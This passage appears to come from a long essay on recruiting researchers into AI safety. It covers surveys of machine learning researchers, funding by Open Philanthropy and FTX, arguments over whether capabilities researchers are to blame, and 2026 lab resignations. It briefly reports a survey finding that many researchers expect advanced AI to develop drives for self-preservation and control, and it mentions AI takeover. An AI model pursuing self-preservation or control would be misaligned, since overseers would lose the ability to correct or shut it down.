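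Field suggests that some doubt may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That is possible, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read the literature and learn its terms. The safety researchers could also account for much of the correlation. They use the vocabulary at work, and they were far less inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, averaging 1.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale. Even a few such people could produce a weak correlation across the whole sample if knowing the research had changed no one's mind.

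Field's reading experiment is better evidence about causes. Field randomly assigned each respondent a passage by Russell, by the technologist Bill Joy or by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who told a vivid story of AI in the near future, or a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to establish that the readings had any effect. The test was weak, because each passage took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. Still, some sceptics clearly had reasons of their own, including one who objected that the author had simply extended the line on a graph.

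Some respondents also accepted an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Most (77%) thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. A recruiter could have discussed the danger with many of these researchers without using the term "instrumental convergence".

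### What safety experts regretted

McLean interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked about the movement's big mistakes. Eight said AI safety was too insular, and their examples included neglect of AI ethics, universities and the social sciences. Two complained of jargon and science-fiction language. They thought "p(doom)", "x-risk" and "HPMOR" (*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction) put newcomers off and sounded cultish.

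Six experts wanted better communication with the wider world, and four thought that some people in the movement pushed views that were too extreme or weird. Their examples included Yudkowsky's confidence that things would go wrong and the protests of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. Krueger, by contrast, thought people were too scared to say that AI might take over, even though such language was clear and got attention.

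These counts are minimums, because McLean did not cover every topic in every interview. Two people complained about the jargon, but the other fifteen did not necessarily approve of it. Everyone McLean approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available to answer the criticisms of it. The interviews are good evidence that senior insiders saw a problem with their own side, but only indirect evidence of how outsiders reacted.

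One reader of the interviews rejected the complaint about jargon because they thought the field needed the concept of x-risk and saw no obvious way to make it sound less weird. The reader advised safety people to become more charismatic and better at communicating. A commenter on Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023), an essay urging safety researchers to write for academic venues, similarly argued that climate modellers should spend most of their time talking to one another in their own jargon, and that others could explain the work to the public.

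This is a good defence of technical terms, but not of using them on strangers. Climate modellers talking among themselves are not trying to recruit anyone, and a recruiter can say "human extinction" almost as quickly as "x-risk".

Another reader thought McLean's list of mistakes came from two camps complaining about each other. One camp wanted the movement to be less theoretical, insular and extreme, and to stop advocating a pause. The other wanted more independent thinking, more distance from the leading AI companies and more attention to policy. The reader acknowledged that a person could consistently hold some views from each camp. But a recruiter who softened the message for academics could expect criticism from people who already found it too timid.

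### Writing for a forum instead of a conference

Safety researchers who wrote mainly for LessWrong and the Alignment Forum could assume that readers knew the earlier posts, so they had little need to change how they wrote. To publish at a conference, they would have had to define their terms, relate their work to earlier research and satisfy reviewers who might know nothing of their community.

Krueger used the forums himself and described how they looked to other academics. He wrote that LessWrong users had endorsed arguments that relied on unstated assumptions, such as that AIs will be "rational agents". According to Transformer, he said this led established researchers to conclude that the forum's users were "at the peak of 'mount stupid'", the point where people know very little and feel most confident. A reader objected that the psychology study usually cited for this idea did not claim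 to find such a peak. Krueger replied that he was only reporting how others saw the forum. He thought many of the arguments contained important intuitions and that careful technical work could rescue them.

Some academics who distrusted the forums were still worried about the dangers of AI. Krueger wrote that several fairly senior machine learning researchers had come to him with concerns. He said such researchers were rightly sceptical of the safety community's solutions and confused about why it had chosen its particular technical problems, but also unfamiliar with its literature. They had few convenient ways to catch up because much of that literature was on the forums.

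In his essay, Krueger suggested "cynically" that not publishing could protect a researcher's position. People who wanted to work on the topic would have to talk to the researcher, and more skilled rivals would be less likely to find the work and criticise it. He said he was not accusing anyone of bad motives. Commenters answered that anyone could follow a link to a forum post and that formatting work for academia took too much time.

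A former neuroscientist in the same discussion thought the forums were better than journals because experts discuss posts in public, without months of waiting, rather than in private as they do with journal articles. Another commenter, who had followed LessWrong for years as an outsider, complained of "breath-taking ignorance of existing work in relevant fields", citing a set of posts that applied the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though the idea were new. Transformer reports a similar complaint from researchers in natural language processing, who are frustrated that newcomers studying models' inner workings barely engage with mainstream venues and tend to rediscover known methods.

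Machine learning researchers trust papers more than forum posts partly because papers come in a familiar form, with experiments and comparisons to earlier work, so a stranger can judge them by the usual standards. A forum post may make sense only to someone who has read many others. Peer review alone does not explain the difference in trust, because researchers also read papers before peer review. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter already.

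Safety researchers who wanted to publish academically could not always do so. In November 2025 one researcher reported that journals had rejected their paper on transformative AI seven times without sending it to reviewers. Another researcher, replying to Krueger, thought that people who called a subject unpublishable were usually wrong and needed to put more work into explaining it and justifying their claims.

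In *An Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay and Riedel announced in 2026 a peer-reviewed journal for work that suited neither a blog nor a machine learning conference. A second *An Alignment Journal* post set out plans to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 a paper. It described forum feedback as fast but "extremely uneven and illegible", with little expert review except for the most popular work, and criticised conferences for focusing too much on short-term capabilities.

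*The Alignment Journal*'s editors hoped to connect LessWrong with other scientists, but one reader thought their announcement addressed only LessWrong, and listed phrases such as "credibly status-accruing" and "counterfactually positive impact". The editors replied that "it's just how we tend to talk" and promised more conventional wording. The journal later announced a board of eight senior editors, including professors at MIT and Stanford and a former MIRI research associate, and planned to open submissions to everyone that October.

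## Money spent on recruiting and what it signalled

Campus groups could offer free dinners, retreats and paid positions because a few wealthy donors covered the cost. By 2022 the sums were far larger than most student societies handle, and some people judged the recruiters by their money before hearing their arguments.

### Who paid, and how much

Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. The Anchorage Daily News reported in 2023 that the foundation had spent nearly half a billion dollars on building a supply of people to work on the dangers of AI. That total covered much more than student groups. It also paid for think tanks, YouTube channels, prize competitions, research grants and scholarships. Two Stanford academics received more than $1.5 million to start an initiative on existential risk. The initiative supported student research, held an annual conference and sponsored the campus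 AI safety group.

According to the same report, an undergraduate leader's yearly pay could reach $80,000. The leader could also get $14,500 towards health insurance and a group budget of as much as $100,000. Few students are likely to have come near these limits. Open Philanthropy's terms for the fellowship offered undergraduates in the United States $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time work and proportionately less for part-time work, and most fellows worked 15 hours a week or less. Group expenses were commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year.

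The $100,000 group budget matches a different programme, Open Philanthropy's Century Fellowship, which automatically offered that amount to fellows who supported student groups. The fellowship was a selective two-year award that undergraduates could rarely hold. The newspaper may have combined the terms of the two programmes.

The table compares the pay with a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship, one of the most sought-after ways to fund an American doctorate.

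| Recipient in the United States | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| Undergraduate organiser, full-time | $45,000–$80,000 |
| Undergraduate organiser, 15 hours a week | about $17,000–$30,000 |
| Other organiser, full-time | $60,000–$95,000 |
| Century Fellow | $100,000 or more |
| Doctoral student on a National Science Foundation fellowship, 2023 | $37,000 |

A doctoral student who read only the highest figure would learn that an undergraduate could earn twice a researcher's stipend by running a discussion group. Part-time organisers earned less than that in total, but even the lowest hourly rate was higher than the fellowship's.

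The programme was small compared with the half-billion total. Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* records about $7.6 million in grants between 2022 and 2025 to organisers at more than 100 universities and local groups. That averages less than $76,000 per university or group for the whole period, which is below the top one-year stipend for an undergraduate.

The other big donor of 2022 was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose Future Fund supported projects meant to protect humanity's long-term future. In *I feel anxious that there is all this money around*, Nathan Young (2022) thought an ordinary EA member could get a $10,000 grant more easily than a year earlier. Young had lived on about $12,000 a year for several years after university and found it surreal to be able to apply for five times as much. Readers of the essay also discussed the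 Atlas Fellowship, which offered $50,000 each to 100 people of high-school age.

### Waste, paid belief and hidden strings

Someone who heard about this spending could conclude that the recruiters were wasting money, that they believed in AI risk because it paid, or that they wanted something in return. Each suspicion needs a different answer. For example, a budget showing that a retreat was good value won't reassure a guest who wonders why a stranger is paying for the weekend.

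Spending on food, flights and hotels is the easiest to see as wasteful. George Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, recalled EA gatherings where members shared a discomfort about eating in expensive restaurants, but EA groups were now paying for weekly restaurant dinners. People asked him whether his transatlantic flights to conferences were a good use of charitable money, and he found himself answering objections to EA's spending more often than to its ideas. Some of the critics were committed members. Rosenfeld thought most of the programmes were probably worth their cost, but he worried that they looked self-serving.

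EA was unusually open to this complaint because it taught people to ask what else their money could buy. Rosenfeld's essay puts the cost of saving a life at about $5,000, so a reader could compare any hotel bill with that figure. One of his readers described a party where hundreds of pounds' worth of food, bought with EA money, went mostly uneaten. The reader said they would have been much less likely to stay in the movement if this had happened early on.

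Frugality put some people off too. Another reader had doubted that EA members took their ideals seriously, because they hesitated to pay for retreats and good salaries even when their own calculations favoured it. A third, who hired staff, said candidates asked why such important work did not pay far above market rates more often than they asked why it paid so much. Job applicants probably care more about pay than people first hearing about the movement do, so both reactions could be common.

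Stipends, scholarships and prizes raise the suspicion that people are being paid to believe, because they go to those who accept or promote an idea. Rosenfeld imagined a first-year student who reads a free book about EA and learns that anyone who starts a group will be paid and flown to conferences. He called this "the best deal that any student society can currently offer" and asked how hard the student would look for flaws in the argument. A few years earlier, joining had usually meant giving money away, so most members had probably joined because the arguments convinced them.

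Rosenfeld was describing motivated reasoning, the tendency to find good arguments for whatever suits us. It requires no dishonesty, and even an organiser who deserved the pay might find it hard to admit a doubt. Rosenfeld thought the danger was greatest in longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a top priority, because it had the most money, the most complex philosophy and the least feedback to reveal mistakes. He had met several organisers who were not convinced of longtermism but pursued it anyway because of the money.

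The same suspicion applies to the people recruiters hoped to persuade. An engineer at a frontier lab earns far more than a student organiser and has a stronger financial reason to believe the lab's work is safe. Pay is a reason to give less weight to anyone's sincerity, but it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous.

Gifts to newcomers, such as free tea, books and weekends away, suggest that the recruiter wants something. Most people feel some duty to return a favour, so a large one from a stranger makes them wonder what they will be expected to do in return. Rosenfeld advised funders to make clear, where it was true, that a grant did not depend on agreeing with the movement. He also wanted groups to explain why an activity mattered and that cost need not stop anyone, rather than advertise that people with money would pay students to do it.

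### What the Harvard retreat survey measured

One reader complained that Rosenfeld had relied on a few casual remarks and asked for a proper survey. An organiser of Harvard's EA group replied with results from its spring retreat, where guests were asked on an anonymous form to rate how uncomfortable the spending made them from 1 to 10. All 18 people who filled in the form answered the question. The mean was 3.1, the median was 3 and the most common answer was 1.

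One guest answered 9 on the discomfort scale, but the organiser thought it more likely than not that they had read it backwards. The same guest praised the planning, suggested adding daily Covid tests, which would have cost more, and gave another 9 when asked whether the retreat had made them want to be part of the EA community. Nobody mentioned money when asked what they thought of the retreat or what the group should improve.

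The survey is fair evidence that the spending did not spoil the weekend for most of the guests. It cannot show how other people reacted, because anyone who disliked the idea of a free retreat could stay at home. If 40 students had considered going and 20 had decided against it because the offer seemed extravagant or suspicious, the 18 survey responses would have been the same. The guests had also accepted the hospitality, which may have made them slower to object to it.

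The organiser acknowledged the selection problem. A better survey would have included everyone who received an invitation, but it would still have missed the machine learning researchers who only heard about such retreats from colleagues.

### Attracting people who wanted only the money

A later essay on the same forum argued that Rosenfeld had overlooked the biggest danger. He had worried about well-meaning people who looked bad or reasoned badly, but easy money would also attract people who did not share the movement's aims. If they merely took half the funds, the movement would do half as much good. The writer considered that bearable but expected something worse, based on what happens to managers in large companies. People who want only money and power work harder to get them, prefer colleagues who will not expose them, and mislead whoever is supposed to check their work. Honest people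 then leave, and unless someone intervenes, the opportunists end up with nearly everything.

The evidence for this was thin. The author had heard second-hand remarks that saying a few of the right words would get a person free things, and knew one recipient of a large grant who admitted that their case was weak by the donor's own standards. Readers replied that funders turned down many applicants and that groups had to show results to get more money. Others thought that few people were pure opportunists. A more common case might be someone who starts out honest, has a project fail and learns to exaggerate a little in the next report.

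Open Philanthropy shared some of the concern. Bergal and Zabel, who ran its university grants, wrote in August 2022 that better pay could attract people who only pretended to share its goals. They saw a particular risk in paying student group organisers, whose results are hard to measure. Their programme had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organisers it had assessed directly, and an acceptance rate of 60% would not deter many opportunists.

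Trevor Klee made a similar case against the Future Fund that September. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, he supported its focus on existential risk but thought it was giving money away faster than it could learn to spend it well. A reply on Klee's site defended two of the applicants he had criticised, who had answered objections to their projects at length and seemed to be describing their life's work. But the writer did not know them, and applicants can be sincere about projects that do not deserve funding.

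### The collapse of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers tried to withdraw deposits that it no longer had. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. People who had planned a year's work around a grant had to find other funding, and those who had already been paid faced the possibility that FTX's creditors would want the money back. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

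The collapse also changed how people saw the earlier spending. In March 2022, Young had thanked Bankman-Fried for working hard, taking risks and giving money away. After November, the same gifts looked like the proceeds of a fraud, and a student who had taken a free trip could wonder whose savings had paid for it. Critics who had called the spending extravagant could now also object to the source of the money.

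The FTX fraud supported Rosenfeld's worry about judgement. Rosenfeld had warned that people find it hard to see problems when they are spending a funder's money, and EA, a movement proud of its careful reasoning, had trusted a man whose money it was spending. Professional investors also misjudged FTX, so the mistake was not unique to EA. The fraud did not show that the recruiters were insincere, and it had no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

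Paid recruiting survived because Open Philanthropy's money did not come from FTX, though AI safety now depended more heavily on a single funder. The foundation closed the Century Fellowship to new applicants in September 2023, but said this was mainly because it now preferred shorter grants for specific activities.

### Why funders thought the money was necessary

When Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, a researcher could expect little money or status from working on it. The Anchorage Daily News reports that its spokesman, Mike Levine, said in 2023 that others had neglected the theoretical risks partly because they seemed speculative, and compared this with the foundation's work on pandemics before Covid. Transformer reports that American government agencies still have little interest in funding alignment research. A student who wanted to enter the field therefore needed private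 funding or savings, and unpaid posts would have favoured students with wealthy parents.

Bergal and Zabel argued that organisers did demanding work and had other options. Organisers led discussions with very bright students, advised their peers and ran large events, often without a manager. Some promising people had turned to other work because the pay was low. Zabel was confident that raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it increased the chance of a very strong group, rather than an average one, by five percentage points. The estimate depends on how much a strong group is worth, and Zabel said the foundation's calculations were hard to share because they were rough and partly confidential.

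Zabel also expected people to object less when an AI safety group paid well than when an EA group did. AI safety is associated with the highly paid technology industry, and an AI safety group does not implicitly claim to be the best possible use of money. This is plausible, though it would have made little difference to listeners who knew that the same donors funded both.

Safety organizations compete for researchers mainly with the frontier labs. Transformer puts the average computer science doctoral stipend at about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. A $40,000 stipend would imply a salary of about $200,000, not counting any company shares. One of Young's readers noted in 2022 that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, was advertising several mid-level jobs at $100,000 to $170,000. Those salaries were high for a charity, but an engineer could still earn less by leaving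 a lab for one of those jobs.

The comparison with lab salaries is a good argument for paying researchers properly, but a weaker defence of restaurant dinners for undergraduates, who were not giving up a lab salary to attend. Open Philanthropy has since stopped paying undergraduate organisers but still funds the research careers that the student groups were meant to encourage.

Academics have also noticed that money can make a subject popular. The publication Transformer quotes a 2024 paper in which Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the rush to study models' inner workings: "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

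### The sums in 2026

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, spends far more on AI safety than it did when students complained about free dinners. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organization expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. By comparison, its giving to all causes in 2025 was just over $1 billion, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

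Much of the new money goes to established researchers. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and encourages the groups it funds to raise salaries to compete for talent. It also approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. Rosenfeld, who criticised free spending in 2022, is now a deputy director at Coefficient Giving and helped lead a project to speed up its grants.

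The complaint that AI has taken the money for mosquito nets is now weaker. Coefficient Giving and its main donors have committed $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028 to the recommendations of GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective global health charities. Reid (2026) explains in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that $2 billion of this is for extra work on malaria. Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitment is $1 billion, about the same as its expected spending on AI safety.

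The suspicion that people in AI safety are paid for their beliefs has a new basis, because much of the field's future funding may come from AI companies' success. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic had gone public by late November, when Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how much safety funding would survive a crash in the frontier labs' value. Chen suspected that two of the field's largest established donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, also had much of their wealth tied to AI.

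## The claim that capabilities research is morally blameworthy

Many people in AI safety think the companies whose success may soon fund their field are also the main source of the danger. Some go further and make the culpability claim, that a person who does capabilities research is morally to blame for the risk it adds. Neither Hobbhahn nor the campus organisers describe telling a researcher this, but a researcher whose job is to make AI more capable can infer it after hearing at a talk that more capable AI may kill everyone.

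### From risk to blame

The full argument needs five premises:

1. Advanced AI may cause a catastrophe.
2. Capabilities research makes that catastrophe more likely.
3. The researcher knows this or ought to know it.
4. The researcher could do something else.
5. People are to blame for adding to a grave risk to others if they know or ought to know about it and could do otherwise, unless they have a good enough reason.

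It follows that a capabilities researcher without a good enough reason is to blame. People who make the accusation seldom state the fifth premise, but much of the disagreement is about what counts as a good enough reason. A surgeon does nothing wrong by risking a patient's life when the operation is worth the risk and the patient has agreed to it. A researcher may think AI is worth the risk too, since it could cure diseases, but most of the people who would bear that risk haven't agreed to it.

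"This work does harm", "this person is to blame" and "this person is bad" are separate judgements, and each needs more support than the one before. If AI is dangerous and capabilities research adds to the danger, the work does harm whatever the researcher knew. Blame also depends on what the researcher knew and could have done. A driver whose brakes fail without warning may kill a pedestrian and deserve no blame, while one who kills someone while reading a text deserves a great deal. Even the second driver may otherwise be kind and careful, so one act is poor evidence of bad character.

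People easily confuse the three judgements in conversation. "Your work is dangerous" is a claim about technology, which a researcher can dispute with evidence, but it can sound like a judgement of the researcher.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much harm one person might be responsible for under this argument. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people and otherwise kills nobody. That makes 800 million expected deaths, the average over the possible outcomes. If 100,000 researchers share the responsibility equally, each is responsible for 8,000 expected deaths. Suppose also that if one of them had chosen another career, other people would have done 99% of the same work. That researcher's choice then accounts for the remaining 1%, or 80 expected deaths.

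Eighty deaths would be a terrible result for one career, but the estimate depends on numbers nobody has measured, and changing them one at a time gives very different answers.

| Change to the example | Expected deaths per researcher |
|---|---|
| No change | 80 |
| The risk is 1% | 8 |
| Others would have done 90% of the work | 800 |
| Others would have done all of the work | 0 |
| Only 1,000 researchers share the responsibility | 8,000 |
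| AI also prevents 400 million deaths | 40 |
| AI also prevents 1 billion deaths | −20 (20 lives saved) |

The risk estimate is the most familiar source of disagreement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. A narrower outcome cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so these answers are too rough for precise calculations.

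The number of people who share the responsibility is just as uncertain. In a 2022 online debate about recruiting capabilities researchers, one participant guessed that fewer than 1,000 people were responsible for most progress in general capabilities. Another put the number of AI researchers and engineers in the hundreds of thousands. Both could be right because they were counting different groups.

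Responsibility also need not be divided equally. Suppose 1,000 frontier researchers cause 90% of the danger and the other 99,000 cause the rest. If others would still have done 99% of each person's work, a frontier researcher accounts for 7,200 expected deaths and each of the others for about eight. Dividing responsibility by power would put more of it on executives and investors, because they can stop a project rather than just leave it.

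It is easy to overestimate what would be lost by slowing capabilities research. The cures it might lead to would come later, so the loss would be only the benefits from the years of delay. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about six million more deaths. The delay would still save lives on balance if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, since 0.075% of 8 billion people is six million. For someone who thinks a delay would not make AI safer, those six million deaths are a reason to continue the research.

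The example also assumes that danger grows in proportion to the amount of research. Perhaps one researcher only makes a dangerous system arrive sooner. If 100,000 people need ten years to build it, an equal share of that time is about 53 minutes per person. If others would have done 99% of the researcher's work anyway, the researcher brings the system forward by about half a minute. The harm depends on what everyone else would have done with the extra time.

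### Parfit on small contributions to large harms

The British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this kind of arithmetic in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and gave reasons to distrust both the equal share of 8,000 deaths and the difference of 80.

He argued against equal shares by imagining a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft, who can all be saved if four people stand on a platform to raise the lift. Three rescuers are there and a fourth is ready to join them. You could take the fourth place, or go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. Dividing the credit equally gives you 25 lives for joining the rescue, which looks better than ten. But all 110 people live only if you go elsewhere, because the ten others die if you join. An equal share can therefore be a bad guide to what someone should do.

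Judging people only by the difference they make can also give the wrong answer. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, yet it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

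Parfit applied the same idea to very small effects. He imagined a thousand torturers, each pressing a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of any one button, but together the torturers cause agony. Parfit thought each torturer acted wrongly. His conclusion is the best philosophical support for the culpability claim, because it means that "my part was tiny" and "it would have happened anyway" are not complete defences.

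It doesn't follow that AI researchers are like the torturers, who certainly cause agony and have no good reason to press their buttons. Parfit also held that the group that does harm together is only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Researchers who study, say, automatic crop counting are probably outside that group if the dangerous systems would still exist had they all chosen another subject.

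### Who has made the accusation

In a series of Twitter posts in 2022, Kerry Vaughan, who had previously worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, criticised groups trying to build AGI. Vaughan argued that they were recklessly endangering the world. The accusation depended heavily on the claim that they knew the risks and carried on anyway.

One respondent denied that people in these groups knew the risks, saying nobody had explained the case clearly enough. Another thought there were more than enough good introductions, but agreed that many researchers had never heard the argument in any detail. A third doubted that better explanations would help much, since it is hard to convince people that their jobs do harm when their salaries depend on not seeing it. The culpability claim is weakest if the first respondent is right, because researchers who have never heard a serious argument about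 the danger should hear one before they are blamed.

Also in 2022, a behavioural scientist proposed recruiting very large numbers of capabilities researchers into safety and making their current work less prestigious. The example was the oil industry, which pays well but has lost much of its prestige. A critic warned that researchers might find an organised effort to convert them one by one "weird or even ethically objectionable".

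Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, made shame a central part of the strategy. In his first long essay on the subject, in May 2023, he predicted that lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and violent misuse would cause a moral backlash, and that AI research would slow as talent, money and suppliers withdrew. He expected researchers to be especially vulnerable because they were used to high status and could easily move to other work, such as computer games or cybersecurity. He imagined landlords refusing to rent to them and parents disowning them. Miller opposed violence and said he took no position on whether the backlash would be good.

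By 2025 Miller was urging people worried about extinction to stigmatise those who led, worked in, funded or defended the AGI industry. "We have to denounce them as the Bad Guys," he wrote in an online discussion that year. He thought that after a period of intense shame and social isolation, they should have a chance to redeem themselves by exposing what their former employers had done and joining the campaign against superintelligence. His proposal was therefore partly a plan for recruitment.

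Miller also condemned safety researchers at the labs, whose work he called performative. Another critic had argued in early 2024 that technical safety research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did more harm than good. This critic was mainly concerned with the effects of the work, whereas Miller condemned the people who did it. The critic pointed out that safety research overlaps with capabilities research, that a respected safety team can help a company attract idealistic recruits and reassure politicians, and that managers can move safety staff to commercial projects. 80,000 Hours, which advertised lab jobs, disagreed and thought that working at a lab could be the best step for some of its readers, even in a role outside safety.

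These are a few outspoken people online, and their posts cannot show how many recruiters agreed with them. Some people in AI safety had the same fears but did not share their conclusion.

### Does a sincere warning have to include blame?

Miller's best argument for stigma was that people won't believe a warning from someone who refuses to blame anyone. A parent who sees a stranger threaten a child will denounce the stranger and call for help. Miller thought people expected the same of anyone who said that AI companies were endangering everyone's children. If safety advocates say this but treat the companies' employees as ordinary friends and housemates, people may decide that the advocates don't believe it themselves.

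This is a fair account of how people judge sincerity, but moral criticism of someone's work can also show that a warning is serious. One reader answered Miller with a story from the Talmud, in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of hooligans who torment him and his wife, Berurya, tells him to pray for an end to their sins instead. The reader was willing to call a researcher's work evil, and even to hold someone who ignored expert warnings responsible for the result, but thought that calling the researcher evil would make it harder for them to change their mind gradually. The reader reserved that judgement for the few who had thought about human extinction and approved of it.

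Another reader worried about mistakenly calling someone evil, because that means telling others not to trust the person, and withdrawing the remark is not enough to put it right. This reader supported some stigma against working at AI companies and had joined protests outside them, but did not think most of their employees were evil.

Miller replied that a decade of polite conversation had failed. He said well-meaning people had joined the labs to make them safer, but the race had accelerated. His impatience is understandable, but the failure of politeness is not evidence that shame would work, and at least one lab researcher who read the discussion said it would not.

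People can also show that they are sincere by giving something up. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reported that researcher Jacob Coxon resigned two months before his shares would have vested. His resignation gave listeners good reason to think he meant what he said, and he had not needed to call any of his colleagues evil.

### The resignations of 2026

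Coxon, who was 27, announced his departure in seven posts on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Pretraining is capabilities research, so he had done the kind of work that Vaughan and Miller condemned.

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, though not fake.

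Coxon's language changed when he addressed individual researchers. He asked them to think about what the next few years would feel like, and whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Nolan describes this as a call to follow Coxon's lead, but a researcher could call for different conditions without resigning. Coxon blamed the companies and asked their employees to act, though his questions were plainly meant to make silence uncomfortable.

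Several colleagues supported his account of what people at Anthropic believed. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried. The personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recounts that even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" before publishing a plan to keep building.

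These statements make it much harder for senior staff at Anthropic to say they did not know about the risk. In 2022 the reply to Vaughan was that lab employees had not understood the danger, but four years later some of the most senior were describing it in public. They now dispute whether stopping would help.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, described former colleagues who wanted to do right but felt trapped, because less conscientious people would take their places if they stopped and they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. Benton blamed competition for pushing every frontier company to put too little effort into safety. Benton asked the public to demand more openness and outside checks, and went to work for METR, an independent organisation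 that evaluates AI systems.

Yoshua Bengio made the most direct request in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), which addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that he was not passing judgement on people who stayed, and acknowledged that they had information and resources that outsiders lacked. He asked them to consider honestly whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be "pushing humanity towards the brink", and told those who truly put safety first that it was time to leave.

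That last request makes his disclaimer less convincing. If people who truly put safety first should leave, a reader who stays may conclude that Bengio doubts their commitment. He was harsher about the chief executives, who he said had often spoken of the risk but not done enough about it. He also had jobs to fill at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build safer AI, which needed "people like you". The Canadian and German governments had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

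Bengio softened the appeal by including himself. His research on deep learning had helped make current systems possible, and for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning. His account separates the three judgements well. He says his work may have contributed to a grave danger and accepts some blame for ignoring the warnings, but nothing in the account suggests that he is a bad man.

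### "Someone else would do it"

The most common defence of a lab job, called replaceability, is that the work would go on without any one employee. When an engineer leaves, the company hires the next candidate, and the research loses only the difference between the two people's work and some time while the new one settles in. That is why the estimate in the worked example falls from 8,000 expected deaths to 80.

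Nobody knows whether 99% is realistic. It may be too low for a competent engineer on a large team, since many others could do the job. It is probably too high for the few people whose ideas change what a lab does. The enormous salaries labs offer top researchers suggest that labs don't consider them easy to replace. A group that leaves together is also harder to replace than one person.

A public resignation can matter for reasons unrelated to the lost work. paddo reports that Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September. Similar posts drew far fewer views, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jan Leike's, after he left OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's, after he left Anthropic in February 2026, had about 1 million. Lichtenberg thinks the timing helped Coxon, because Americans had recently turned against data centres.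 A researcher deciding whether to resign could not count on as much attention as Coxon received.

Replaceability also weakens a common argument for staying. If a safety-minded engineer would do the same capabilities work as anyone else, they can take credit only for what they would do differently, such as slowing a risky release or warning the public. In the 2024 debate over lab jobs, one reader thought capabilities staff might be especially useful in this way, because they could see more of the dangerous work than the safety team and their colleagues would find it harder to dismiss their worries as part of the job. Coxon, who worked on pretraining rather than safety, was this kind of insider.

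Replaceability is incomplete as a moral defence, for the reason Parfit gave. Someone who sells weapons to a murderer can't escape blame just because the shop across the road sells them too. Replaceability is a better reason to doubt that one departure would make the world much safer, so a recruiter overpromises by telling a researcher that leaving will slow the race.

### Distance from the frontier and honest doubt

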